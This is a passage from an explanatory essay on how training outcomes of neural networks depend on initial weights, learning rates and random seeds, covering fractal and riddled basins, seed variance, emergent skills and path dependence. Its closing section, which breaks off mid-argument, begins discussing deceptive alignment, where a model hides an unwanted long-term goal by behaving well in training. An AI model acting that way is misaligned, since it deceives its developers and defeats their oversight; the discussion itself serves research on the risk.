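Kolen and Pollack, in *Back Propagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions* (1990), drew such maps for a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, which learned simple logical functions. They varied the starting values of two of its nine weights over a 200 × 200 grid and kept the other seven starting values fixed. Each map took 40,000 training runs of at most 200 passes through the four training examples.

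Kolen and Pollack mapped the starting points of networks trained on the function "or". When they coloured the map by how long each run took to learn, it looked mostly smooth. They then coloured the same region by solution, treating two trained networks as the same if all nine weights had the same signs. Of the 512 possible sign patterns, 37 appeared, and the boundaries between them formed a swirl. They magnified the swirl about 12,500 times and still found new triangular patterns, so runs from neighbouring starting points could learn equally fast and end at different weights.

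Some of the 37 patterns may be the same solution with its neurons swapped, since Kolen and Pollack used the signs only as an approximation. In this experiment, their starting weights also ranged from −20 to 20, whereas researchers usually kept them within ±0.5. When they drew random starting weights from ranges between ±2 and ±4, between 5% and 50% of runs failed to learn the "exclusive or" function in 50,000 passes. They concluded that training had seemed reliable because everyone started with small weights, in the "eye of the storm", where it usually succeeded.

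### Learning rates that converge or diverge

In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) kept a network's starting weights fixed and varied the learning rates of its two layers. The network had 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and 272 weights, and he trained it on 272 random examples, usually for 500 full-batch steps. Each image covered 4,096 × 4,096 pairs of learning rates, or about 17 million training runs, and he coloured each point blue if the run converged and red if it diverged. He then doubled the magnification about 50 times, until rounding errors in 64-bit arithmetic became visible.

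The boundary was fractal over more than ten orders of magnitude. The same was true when he used ReLU or no activation function, small batches, or a single training example, and when he varied the average starting weight instead of one of the learning rates. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (Torkamandi, 2025) gives estimated dimensions from 1.17 to 1.98 for these experiments. A smooth curve has dimension 1, and a boundary that almost fills the plane has a dimension close to 2.

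Sohl-Dickstein chose by hand where to zoom in, so the images don't show how much of the whole boundary is fractal. He points out that part of the boundary can't be fractal. If the first layer's learning rate is tiny, only the output layer learns, so training reduces to linear regression, whose boundary is smooth.

Fractal boundaries can arise without a complicated network. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) adds cosine ripples to simple losses and finds fractal boundaries once the ripples are strong enough to make the loss non-convex. Liang and Montúfar prove that adding a penalty on large weights to the loss makes the smooth boundary between convergence and divergence fractal in the two-weight network and its larger relatives. They use the problem's symmetries to reduce it to a plane, where the boundary has an estimated dimension of 1.249.

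They attribute this fractal, and the unpredictable choice of minimum near the smooth boundary, to folding. Near the boundary, one step of gradient descent maps several separate pieces of weight space onto the same region. Each stretch of boundary in that region is therefore reached from several smaller stretches, each of those from several that are smaller still, and so on.

Torkamandi repeated the learning-rate experiment with a transformer of 95,973 weights trained to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. One learning rate applied to the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, and the other to the rest of the network. The dimension ranged from 1.54 to 1.98, depending on the region.

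The transformer result is weaker evidence for a fractal. Torkamandi counted a run as converged if its late losses met thresholds for their average, their variance and their improvement over the early losses. Near such a threshold, small irregular differences in loss can change a point's colour on the map even if no run diverges. A map coloured by random coin flips would also have a dimension close to 2 and look similar at every magnification, so a dimension of 1.98 cannot rule out noise. The finest grid had steps of 10⁻¹¹, but Torkamandi does not state the precision of the arithmetic. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 0.001 are about 10⁻¹⁰ apart, so many points on such a grid would be rounded to the same learning rate.

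### How much more precision helps

Let f(ε) be the chance that two starting points a distance ε apart lead to different outcomes. Near a smooth boundary, f is proportional to ε. More generally,

f(ε) ∝ ε^φ

where φ is the uncertainty exponent. It equals the dimension of the space minus the dimension of the boundary, a relation that *Asymmetric coupling of nonchaotic Rulkov neurons* (2024) applies to a model of nerve cells. To halve f, one must divide ε by 2^(1/φ). For a smooth boundary, φ is 1 and twice the precision is enough. For Liang and Montúfar's fractal, φ is 2 − 1.249 = 0.751, and it takes about 2.5 times the precision.

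In these fractals, the boundary has no area, and almost every point lies in a solid patch of one colour. Anyone who knows the starting point more precisely than its distance to the patch's edge can predict the outcome with certainty. A riddled basin has no solid patches, because however closely you zoom in on any of its points, a nonzero fraction of the nearby starting points lead elsewhere.

### How a basin becomes riddled

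Ly and Gong argue in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, which they published in October 2025 and have since revised, that neural network training has riddled basins. Their smallest example has two hidden neurons, each with one incoming weight u and one outgoing weight v. The output is

v₁σ(u₁x) + v₂σ(u₂x)

where σ is an odd activation function, such as tanh, which means that reversing the sign of its input reverses the sign of its output.

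Because of symmetry, neurons that start identical stay identical, so a run that starts with u₁ = u₂ and v₁ = v₂ never leaves the plane of settings where these equalities hold. A run that starts on the plane where u₁ = −u₂ and v₁ = −v₂ also stays there, because reversing the signs of both of a neuron's weights doesn't change its contribution to the output.

The second ingredient is chaos inside the plane, which occurs at a learning rate of η = 2.7. The third is weak attraction from the sides. At this learning rate, the difference between the two neurons shrinks on average but grows along some of the paths that the chaotic motion can follow. If it shrank at every step, every run that started close enough to the plane would end in it, and the basin would be solid there.

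A simplified map shows why this combination leads to riddling. Let x, between 0 and 1, be the position within the plane, and let y be the distance from it. At every step, x changes to the fractional part of 3x, which is chaotic with a Lyapunov exponent of ln 3, while y doubles if x was below 1/3 and halves otherwise. Since x is below 1/3 a third of the time, y typically shrinks by about 21% per step. A run escapes to a different outcome if y reaches 1.

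Let p be the chance that y ever rises to double its present value. It either doubles at once, with probability 1/3, or first halves and then has to double twice, so

p = 1/3 + (2/3)p²

which gives p = 1/2. A run that starts at y = 1/1,024 must double its distance ten times over, and it escapes with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The chance gets smaller closer to the plane but never reaches zero.

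Every interval of x, however short, also contains starts that escape. If we write x in base 3, its first digit determines whether y doubles at the first step, its second digit determines the second step, and so on. The first twenty digits determine only the first twenty steps. A run that has not escaped by then is still a positive distance from the plane, so some starts with the same twenty digits escape later. The same holds for any finite number of digits. The basin of the plane therefore contains 99.9% of the starts at y = 1/1,024 but no complete interval of them.

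We can also calculate the uncertainty exponent, φ. After n steps, the runs that are still undecided are mostly those with about as many doublings as halvings. Their share falls as (2√(1/3 × 2/3))ⁿ, or about 0.943ⁿ, apart from a factor that changes more slowly. Each extra digit triples the precision, so φ = −ln 0.943/ln 3, or about 0.054.

In the four-weight network, certain repeating paths within the chaotic motion play the role of the doublings. A difference between the neurons grows along these paths. Ly and Gong find a route from such a path to a competing outcome, either the other plane or divergence to infinity, and a wedge-shaped set of starting points follows this route. Because the motion in the plane is chaotic, the earlier points that lead into the wedge lie arbitrarily close to every point of the attractor. Each of these earlier points has its own thin wedge of starting points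 that lead to the competing outcome.

The exponent for this network is 0.080. To halve the chance of a changed outcome, one has to improve the precision by a factor of

2^(1/0.080) = 2^12.5 ≈ 5,800

which is almost four orders of magnitude. A million times more precision would still leave about a third of the original chance, since (10⁻⁶)^0.080 is 0.33.

How riddled the basins are depends on the learning rate η. They are not riddled at η = 0.1, partly riddled and partly solid at η = 1, and completely riddled at η = 2.7. At η = 3 the chaotic motion is only temporary, and runs eventually diverge.

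Even at 2.7, the chaos in the plane may not last for ever. To draw the attractor, Ly and Gong started a run inside the plane and followed it for 100,000 passes through the data. It suddenly diverged after about 94,000. They regard this as an example of how long a run can take to leave, but it is unclear whether rounding errors pushed the run off the plane or whether runs can escape the chaotic set itself. If they can, the set is a very long-lived transient rather than a true attractor, and the basin is riddled only for practical purposes.

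### Evidence from deep networks

Ly and Gong then trained about 500,000 deep networks to look for the same pattern. Their main example is a version of VGG-12, a 12-layer image classifier, narrowed to 12,036 weights and using tanh activations. They trained it to recognise MNIST digits, with the wrong label on half the training images. All runs used the same batches in the same order.

This network also has a symmetry that keeps a run in a subspace once it enters. If all the incoming and outgoing weights of a tanh neuron are zero, their gradients are zero too, so the neuron stays inactive. During training, several neurons in the last hidden layer vanished in this way, and Ly and Gong defined the outcome of a run by which ones vanished.

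A map of 255 × 255 starting points contained 1,772 different outcomes, mixed so finely that it looked like static. Magnifying an area close to one of the subspaces showed that runs ending in it were still mixed with runs that ended elsewhere. Measurements of f(ε), using 1,000 starting points for each of many values of ε, gave an exponent of 0.000 ± 0.002 across ten orders of magnitude. The result was the same on ordinary processors, which repeat a calculation exactly, and on graphics processors, which may not.

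Even after a one-bit change to a weight, only 60.7% of runs reached the same outcome as the original run. Two of these perturbed runs therefore had different outcomes with probability 2 × 0.607 × 0.393 = 0.477, about the same as for much larger perturbations.

Counting vanished neurons can exaggerate the variety of outcomes, because some may differ only in the order of their neurons. Ly and Gong therefore also compared the networks' predictions. The two trained networks disagreed on 2.9% of images, however close their starting points were. Average test accuracy was 97.6%. At least one network is wrong whenever two disagree, so two networks with this accuracy can disagree on at most 4.8% of images, which makes 2.9% substantial.

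The main example is unusual in several ways, and Ly and Gong chose some of its features for convenience. Wrong labels made neurons vanish sooner, and the tanh activation avoided further symmetries that would have made the outcomes harder to identify. They also tested correct labels and other activations, architectures and optimisers. With correct labels on MNIST, the exponent for outcomes was −0.003 ± 0.007, and about 3.5% of predictions differed. This share hardly fell as the perturbation shrank by six orders of magnitude, then dropped to zero for the smallest perturbations because of the limits of computer arithmetic.

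They also fine-tuned BERT, a pre-trained language model, to tell positive from negative film reviews. At a nearly optimal learning rate, pairs of networks disagreed on 27% of reviews on average, and this did not improve across ten orders of magnitude in ε. Because there are only two possible answers, one network must be wrong whenever two disagree, so the average accuracy on these reviews was at most 86.5%. Some of the disagreement therefore came from rather weak classifiers. At a learning rate 500 times smaller, the networks disagreed on only 0.1% of reviews.

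### What a flat curve can prove

These measurements show that extra precision in the starting weights is almost useless within the range that a computer can represent. They are less conclusive about the reason, because a small exponent can also occur without riddling, as the following figures show.

| Boundary | Uncertainty exponent | Extra precision needed to halve the chance of a changed outcome |
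|---|---|---|
| Smooth curve | 1 | 2 times |
| Liang and Montúfar, with a penalty on large weights | 0.75 | 2.5 times |
| Sohl-Dickstein, tanh with small batches | 0.45 | 4.7 times |
| Ly and Gong, four weights | 0.080 | 5,800 times |
| Sohl-Dickstein, highest dimension | 0.02 | 10¹⁵ times |
| Ly and Gong, VGG-12 | At most about 0.002 | At least 10¹⁵⁰ times |

The highest fractal dimension that Sohl-Dickstein reports gives a lower exponent than the riddled basins of the four-weight network, so outcomes can be harder to predict in practice with a thin fractal boundary than with a riddled basin.

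Temporary chaos can also produce a flat curve without any fractal. In the double well at η = 2, each step triples a small difference in angle. If every start is coloured by the sign of x after 100 steps, two starts 10⁻⁴⁰ apart have different signs half the time, just like two starts 10⁻⁵ apart, because both pairs are unrelated by then. The exponent is therefore zero over 35 orders of magnitude. But the map consists of a finite number of solid stripes, which only become visible at a separation of about 3⁻¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁸.

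Something similar could happen in the VGG-12. Its 30 passes through the data take about 14,000 steps. Chaos with a Lyapunov exponent of 0.023 per step would enlarge a difference by ten orders of magnitude in only 1,000 steps. If the network's outcome became fixed after that, f(ε) would be flat over the whole measured range even if every basin were solid at a finer scale.

The curve can be flat, with an exponent of exactly zero, only over a limited range of scales. If a region is divided into basins with definite volumes, even riddled ones, the chance that two random points a distance ε apart lie in different basins goes to zero as ε does. In the riddled four-weight network, this chance falls as ε^0.080.

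The magnified map near the subspace is more specific evidence of riddling, because a solid basin has no holes close to its attractor. However, the starting networks in that map were close to the subspace only in the weights of the neurons that vanish. Their other weights were still untrained, so the networks could be far from the attractor within the subspace. A stricter test would be to take a network that has already settled on the attractor and push it off the subspace by smaller and smaller amounts while training continues at the same learning rate. If the basin is solid, the network would return after every push below a certain size, whereas if it is riddled, some pushes would lead elsewhere however small they were, as in the simplified map.

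Ly and Gong argue that riddling also explains why networks become less sensitive during training but never completely insensitive. The experiments with copied runs only partly support this. Halfway through training, Kwok and colleagues needed perturbations of about 10% to produce a barrier in a ResNet, which looks more like a solid basin than a riddled one. The two experiments don't directly conflict, because a loss barrier is a different outcome from a change in which neurons vanish. The ResNet's learning rate was also falling, and in the four-weight network riddling disappears at low learning rates.

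The proof of riddling covers only the four-weight network, and the evidence for deep networks comes from one pair of researchers. Their claims have become more cautious. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that riddling imposes a "fundamental limit" on reproducibility. In the revised abstract, they call it a "candidate organizing principle" and describe the deep-network results as consistent with riddling.

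An earlier version also contained the argument that the outcome of training is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can predict it correctly for almost all starting points. This argument applies to ideal runs of unlimited length with infinitely precise weights. A real run stops after a fixed number of steps on a computer with finite precision, and anyone can find its outcome by repeating the calculation exactly. The practical version of the claim is that predicting the result may take as much computation as training the network.

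### Does better performance cost reproducibility?

In the main VGG-12 example, the learning rate that gave the best results, η = 0.1, also gave irreproducible outcomes, while at η = 0.001 networks from nearby starts made almost the same predictions. Ly and Gong conjectured a general trade-off between performance and reproducibility. Sohl-Dickstein remarks that the best learning rates usually lie close to the edge of instability, where he found the fractal boundary. This makes automatic tuning hard, because a tiny change can turn a good learning rate into one that fails.

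Comparing learning rates cannot show that irreproducibility improves performance, because the learning rate affects both. Kwok and colleagues made training less sensitive by other means, such as a longer warm-up, and similar experiments could test whether greater stability has to reduce accuracy. Ly and Gong did not see the trade-off when they trained the same VGG-12 on correctly labelled digits, so it is not universal.

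## Repeated runs of the same training recipe

Developers who repeat a training run usually change only the seed, which gives the network new random weights and a new data order. The architecture, data set and procedure stay the same, and nobody in practice picks starting weights from a fine grid. Two such runs start far apart and receive different batches, so differences between the trained networks are not evidence of chaos. Repeated runs instead measure path dependence, which is how much accidents of a training run affect what the network learns. The loss varies very little from seed to seed, even where individual answers and skills vary a lot.

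### Why developers can forecast the loss

Developers forecast the loss of a large model from smaller ones with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the losses of many runs. A common form is

L(t, p) = L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν)

where t is the amount of training data, p is the number of weights, and L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of data or weights removes. (A suitable choice of units absorbs the constants.) The formula has no term for the seed, so it is useful only if the seed makes little difference to the loss.

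In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found that the whole loss curve is regular, not only the final loss. They trained transformers with 10 to 80 million weights on sequences made from small images and from records of chess games. Each model received roughly the amount of data that gives the lowest loss for its computing budget. They subtracted L₀ from each loss curve and rescaled it so that the length of training and the final value were both 1. The curves of small and large models then nearly coincided.

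The scaling law explains why. The cost of training is proportional to tp, and for a fixed cost the loss is lowest when μt^(−μ) = νp^(−ν). The two shrinking terms therefore keep the same ratio, r = ν/μ, at every model size. After a fraction x of its training, a model's rescaled loss is

(r x^(−μ) + 1)/(r + 1)

which does not depend on the size of the model. If μ and ν are both 0.5, for example, every model has 1.5 times its final reducible loss a quarter of the way through training.

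Qiu and colleagues divided each loss curve by its own final value. When the learning rate fell to zero by the end of training, the rescaled curves of different models differed by less than the original curves of a single model differed across seeds. This held for up to the last half of training, and they call it supercollapse. The division makes the result less surprising, because it forces all the curves to agree at the end and gives a run whose loss is slightly high throughout almost the same rescaled curve as one whose loss is slightly low. Supercollapse is good evidence that loss curves have a regular shape, but it doesn't let anyone predict a run's final loss more precisely than the variation across seeds allows. A loss curve, like the central flow at the edge of stability, can be regular while the individual weights move unpredictably.

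### Fifty small language models

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 language models and combined them with five existing ones, giving ten random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. All fifty runs used the same collection of English text and the same settings. At each size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests generally rose along the same curve and ended at a similar value.

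The runs agreed much less on individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. On two sets of science questions, κ settled at about 0.5. If four options are equally popular, a κ of 0.5 means two runs choose the same answer 62.5% of the time. Measures of gender bias also varied widely between seeds, although van der Wal and colleagues attributed this to small and unreliable tests rather than real differences in bias.

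Agreement had peaked earlier, at about 0.7 after 1,000 of the 143,000 steps, probably because all the models were still giving the same wrong answers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found a similar pattern in the next-word probabilities of models trained from five seeds at each size. During the first few hundred steps, the models learned how common each word is and became very similar. Between about step 256 and step 2,000, they began to use context and grew apart, although each model's loss kept falling. Larger models then slowly became more similar again, while the smallest ones hardly did. On rare words, the models ended up less similar than they had been before training.

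Two of the ten runs with 410 million weights went wrong. Their final accuracy was unusually far from the average, and they were the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. Farid compares a loss spike to a ball thrown out of a stiff valley. Spikes can happen because training operates close to the limit of stability. With two failures in ten runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%.

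Van der Wal and colleagues looked in the weights for early signs that a run would go wrong. They described each checkpoint by statistics such as the size and spread of the weights, then used a hidden Markov model to sort the checkpoints into five states. The eight normal runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers skipped a state and later returned to earlier ones, and they departed from this order long before their accuracy dropped. The method is of limited use for forecasting, because a reliable prediction of final accuracy needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps. The near-perfect fit between states and final accuracy also rests on only ten runs, two of which differ greatly from the rest.

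### Larger models, fewer repeats

Repeated runs become rare as models grow because training a large model with many seeds is prohibitively expensive. Developers rarely train a frontier model twice. Among the repeated runs that van der Wal and colleagues list, the largest models have 7 billion weights. Madaan and colleagues trained ten of these models in 2024 but did not release them.

When researchers have trained models with a few billion weights more than once, average scores have varied little. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average test scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a model with 3 billion weights. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports standard deviations from 0.03 to 0.56 percentage points for models with 1.34 and 3.33 billion weights, using three seeds per setting.

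If three runs agree, large differences between typical seeds are unlikely, but three runs can easily miss an occasional failure. If one seed in five fails, as happened at 410 million weights, all three runs will look normal about half the time.

### How much of the spread comes from the test set?

Networks trained with different seeds may be equally good even when their test scores differ. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times for each of several training lengths. After 64 epochs, the highest and lowest test accuracies differed by 1.4 percentage points, and the standard deviation across runs was 0.149 points.

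He then split the 10,000 test images in half. If some seeds produced better networks, runs that did well on one half should also have done well on the other. But the best quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. Choosing the seed with the highest test score would therefore have improved results on new images very little.

Jordan explains this with independent errors. Suppose every run classifies 9,000 easy test images correctly and has a 1/2 chance of getting each of the other 1,000 right, independently. All runs are then equally good, with an expected accuracy of 95%. Their test scores still vary, because the number of errors has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 1/4), or about 16. This is 0.16 percentage points, close to the spread Jordan measured. With a hundred times as many images in the same proportions, the spread would fall to 0.016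 points.

For real images, let εᵢ be the share of runs that get image i wrong. If errors on different images are independent, the variance of the test error over n images is

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

Jordan estimated each εᵢ from his runs and predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points, against the measured 0.149. The small excess gives an estimate of how much the networks really differ, which is a standard deviation of only 0.033 points in accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images.

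He also traces the coin flips to a property called calibration. Suppose a share q of all runs labels each image in a group as a cat, and a share q of those images really are cats. An average run then gets a share 2q(1 − q) of them wrong, while the variance of each error is about q(1 − q), half as much. The variance of the test score in a two-class problem is therefore about the error rate divided by 2n, so one can estimate it from a single run. The formula accurately predicted the spread in 511 two-class tasks that Jordan made from CIFAR-10.

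This result changes how to interpret Summers and Dinneen's finding that a one-bit change varies accuracy about as much as an entirely new start. By Jordan's formula, the spread in accuracy depends only on how often runs get each image wrong, so two sources of randomness that vary the predictions on ambiguous images equally will produce the same spread. Their finding that individual predictions disagree still holds, because runs can have the same average accuracy and give different answers.

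### When runs really do differ in accuracy

Jordan's estimates also show where the argument stops applying.

| Training | Standard deviation on the test set | Estimate for unlimited similar data |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.149 points | 0.033 points |
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 points | 0.52 points |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 0.80 points | 0.21 points |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 2.24 points | 2.08 points |

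After only four epochs, nearly all of the spread between runs reflects real differences between networks. The same is true when BERT-large is fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases, a process known to be unstable. Training BERT-large several times on this task and keeping the best network helps, whereas doing so with BERT-base mostly picks a network that scored well by chance.

A learning rate that is too high has a similar effect. In 1,000 runs at each of several learning rates, the learning rate with the highest average accuracy on CIFAR-10 also had the smallest spread in accuracy. Doubling that learning rate raised the estimated real variance about fivefold. This is evidence against a general trade-off between performance and reproducibility, at least if reproducibility means consistent accuracy. Ly and Gong, who proposed the trade-off, instead measured whether networks make the same predictions.

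The most important exception is inputs that differ from the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet photographs and estimated a real standard deviation of 0.034 points for similar photographs and 0.257 points for sketches of the same objects. He does not know why the variation grows.

One reason could be that the training data leave some behaviour undetermined, as in the linear model whose second input is always zero during training. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reported that language models with similar test scores can generalise very differently. D'Amour and colleagues call the problem underspecification, and found that models trained in the same way can perform differently on stress tests.

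### Skills that only some runs learn

Errors are far from independent if many questions require the same skill, which each run either has or lacks. If a share m of the test questions depends on such a skill and half the runs have it, the test score has a standard deviation of at least m/2, however many questions there are. On CIFAR-10, Jordan's standard deviation of 0.033 points means that only about 7 images in 10,000 could depend on a skill of this kind, but the limit is far higher on other tasks.

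In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, some runs mastered the longer sums, others mostly failed, and few fell in between. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced their original measure, which requires every digit to be right, with one based on the loss.

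Differences between runs can make a skill seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Suppose 40% of runs succeed at one model size and 60% succeed at the next. The most common outcome changes from failure to success, and someone who trains only one model of each size may see a dramatic jump, even though the average over many seeds rises only moderately.

Two peaks also appeared in tests of English grammar. Turning "the dog that has barked is asleep" into a question requires moving "is" rather than the first auxiliary verb, "has". The training questions all fitted both rules, "move the main verb's auxiliary" and "move the first auxiliary". When 90% of the other training sentences favoured the correct rule, most six-layer models applied it to every test sentence, but some applied the wrong rule every time. Three-layer models learned neither rule consistently, so their scores had a single peak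 at around 70%.

The evidence from a practical language model is less direct. To avoid training one from scratch many times, Zhao and colleagues took a model with half a billion weights, randomly reset the weights in its last attention layer and output layer, and trained it further with 80 seeds. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, one group of runs scored near zero and the other scored 25% or more. Random guessing gives 25%, so the first group had failed to learn the answer format, and the gap between the groups was not mainly a difference in knowledge. The distribution of training loss across the seeds had a single smooth peak, so a developer who looked only at the loss would not have noticed the two groups.

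Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar variation in the PolyPythias. In one task, the models had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. This skill appeared abruptly, at a different training step for each seed. All ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million learned it, usually earlier than the smaller models, some of which never did. Each jump coincided with changes in attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier words it uses. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the jump into the model from just before it, most of the skill appeared immediately.

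Some of the runs without the skill may only have needed more training. If the skill has the same chance of appearing at every step, with an average wait of 100,000 steps, 24% of runs would still lack it after 143,000 steps, but only 6% would after 286,000. In that case, nearly all runs would gain the skill with enough training. Longer training may not help a model that has already learned the wrong grammatical rule, because that rule fits the training questions just as well as the right one. One would have to keep training the failed runs to tell the two cases apart.

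### Equal loss, unequal fine-tuning

Differences between seeds can also stay hidden until a model learns a new task. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained a small transformer with 278 seeds on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The statements identified cities only by code names and never gave their coordinates, so the model had to infer a map. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines that connect pairs of cities. The four cities in each fine-tuning example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test mixed the two groups.

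The final pre-training losses of all 278 models lay within 5% of each other, but their accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%. Low loss was a poor predictor of accuracy, as the 27 models with the lowest loss included two of the 15 best, about as many as a random choice of 27 would.

To find the cause, Yang and Park trained two poor models to imitate a good model's internal activity before and during fine-tuning, which raised the poor models' accuracy to 27% and 28%. When the poor models learned to imitate the good model's outputs instead, their accuracy stayed at 7%, even though their outputs became more similar to the good model's. The models therefore behaved much alike on the original data but represented it differently, and their internal representations determined what they could learn next.

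The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary language models, because Yang and Park chose a task that depends heavily on one piece of internal structure. But they also repeated the imitation experiment with Pythia models trained from different seeds. With the 160-million-weight version, accuracy on a test that requires combining two facts rose from 25.6% to 40.3%, but only when the models imitated the deeper layers.

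They also combined the initial weights of ten runs with the data orders of the others. Weights or a data order from a good run did not reliably produce another good model in a new combination, so the outcome depended on both together. Jordan cites earlier studies of image classifiers that disagree about whether initial weights or data order matters more. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used PolyPythias variants in which only one of the two changes, and found slightly more variation from data order.

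*The FID Lottery* (2026) found that in image generators, varying only the random noise used in training reproduced 77% of the full standard deviation in image quality. Varying only the initial weights reproduced 67%, and varying only the data order reproduced 51%. These effects overlap, so they do not simply add up. The paper also repeated one run 24 times with the same seed, leaving only rounding differences between processors, and concluded that rounding does not drive the variation. This seems to conflict with the one-bit experiments of Summers and Dinneen and the single-weight perturbations of Kwok and colleagues. Jordan replicated the one-bit result but found that it depends on how long training lasts, which may explain part of the disagreement.

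### Do different runs learn the same features?

Models from repeated runs look similar inside at a coarse level. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four small language models trained from different seeds and found strikingly similar large-scale structure, with some differences in detail. Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read grammatical and other information from the activity of their fifty models. At each model size, the classifiers worked about equally well for every seed throughout training. This is good evidence that the models contained the same information, though they could still have stored it differently. Yang and Park's models, for instance, had all learned about the same cities but arranged them differently.

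To look more closely at a language model, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to represent the model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Ideally each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as a topic or a part of speech. But the autoencoder's training also depends on a random seed, so two autoencoders trained on the same language model can learn different features.

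The overlap depends heavily on the size of the dictionary. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features had a match in a second autoencoder when the dictionary had 512 entries, but only 54.5% did when it had 32,768. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports 93.3% for a dictionary of 15 features and cites Paulo and Belrose's figure of about 30% for large ones. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) counted two features as a match only if each was the other's closest match, and found that fewer than 4% matched.

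These low figures don't necessarily mean that the autoencoders found different things. Suppose one autoencoder describes a three-dimensional space with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another uses (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (2/3, 2/3, −1/3). Both sets can describe every point in the space. But the highest cosine similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is about 0.67, so none would count as a match at the common threshold of 0.7.

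Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that reappeared across seeds carried most of the information needed to reconstruct a language model's activity and predict its output. The unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but together they often spanned a subspace that did reappear.

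These match rates all compare autoencoders retrained on a single language model, so they measure the reliability of the autoencoders, not the path dependence of the language model. A researcher who uses autoencoders to compare two language models first needs to know how much two autoencoders differ when trained on the same model. Only a larger mismatch between the two models' autoencoders would be evidence that the models learned different features.

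## What sensitivity to training history means for predicting a model

To predict how a model will behave on untested inputs, a developer can look at other models trained with the same recipe or at earlier checkpoints of the same run. Whether either is a good guide depends on how training history affects what a model learns. For example, Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, trained small transformers to decide whether a sequence of brackets is correctly nested, like `(()())`. The training data contained no badly nested sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as `)(`, so a model could fit the data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by only counting the brackets.

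Wang and Murfet trained 100 models, using ten seeds and ten data orders, and tested them on a kind of sequence left out of training. A model that checks how brackets nest scores close to 1, and one that only counts them scores close to 0. The scores formed two groups, with an overall average of 0.310, so most runs had learned the counting shortcut. Two runs could have the same training loss but classify `)(` differently.

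### Two kinds of consistency

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) contrasts two extreme cases. In the first, chance determines what a model learns. Different runs form different circuits (groups of weights that do a particular job) early in training, and these circuits survive to the end. Examining a model halfway through training is therefore a good guide to its final form, but examining another run is not. In the second case, late training replaces the early circuits and all runs converge on the same solution, so one run is a good guide to another, even though a check halfway through may not show how the model will turn out.

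The first world combines two claims, that early circuits differ between runs and that they survive. Hebbar and Hubinger leave open whether these claims go together, but the experiments on copied and repeated runs suggest that one can be true without the other.

| Property | Does another run predict it? | Does an early check of the same run predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Final loss of a language model | Yes, closely | Usually, because loss curves have a regular shape |
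| Whether a Pythia model with 160 or 410 million weights can continue a repeated sequence | Yes, every seed learned this | No, the skill appears abruptly |
| Which linearly connected basin an image classifier ends in | No | Yes, often within the first fifth of training |
| Small differences in an image classifier's test accuracy | No | Hardly, a tenth of the way through |

A commenter on the post objected to asking which world we live in, because some training processes may be path dependent and others not. Developers could then choose a process partly on that basis. The commenter also noted that path dependence is easier to prove than to rule out. Two runs that behave differently prove it, whereas ruling it out requires showing that models agree on practically all inputs.

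Agreement between random repeats also doesn't show that changes to the recipe are harmless. Suppose that only one random start in 10¹⁵ leads to the shortcut. No realistic number of repeats would reveal it, yet using a different penalty on the weights for a hundred early steps might make every run learn it. Two companies with almost the same recipe could therefore get different models even if each company's own runs always agree.

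### Deceptive models in both worlds

Hubinger had already used this distinction in a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. A deceptively aligned model has a long-term goal that its developers do not want, and behaves well in training only so it can pursue that goal later. In training it looks the same as a model with the intended goal, just as the two bracket rules agree on the training data. Hubinger assumes that training is so varied that only models that fully understand what their developers want can do well. He then asks which kind of model gradient descent would find.

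If the path matters, his argument goes as follows:

1. Early in training, a model acquires rough goals that happen to work, such as moving right in a game where the coin is always at the right-hand edge.
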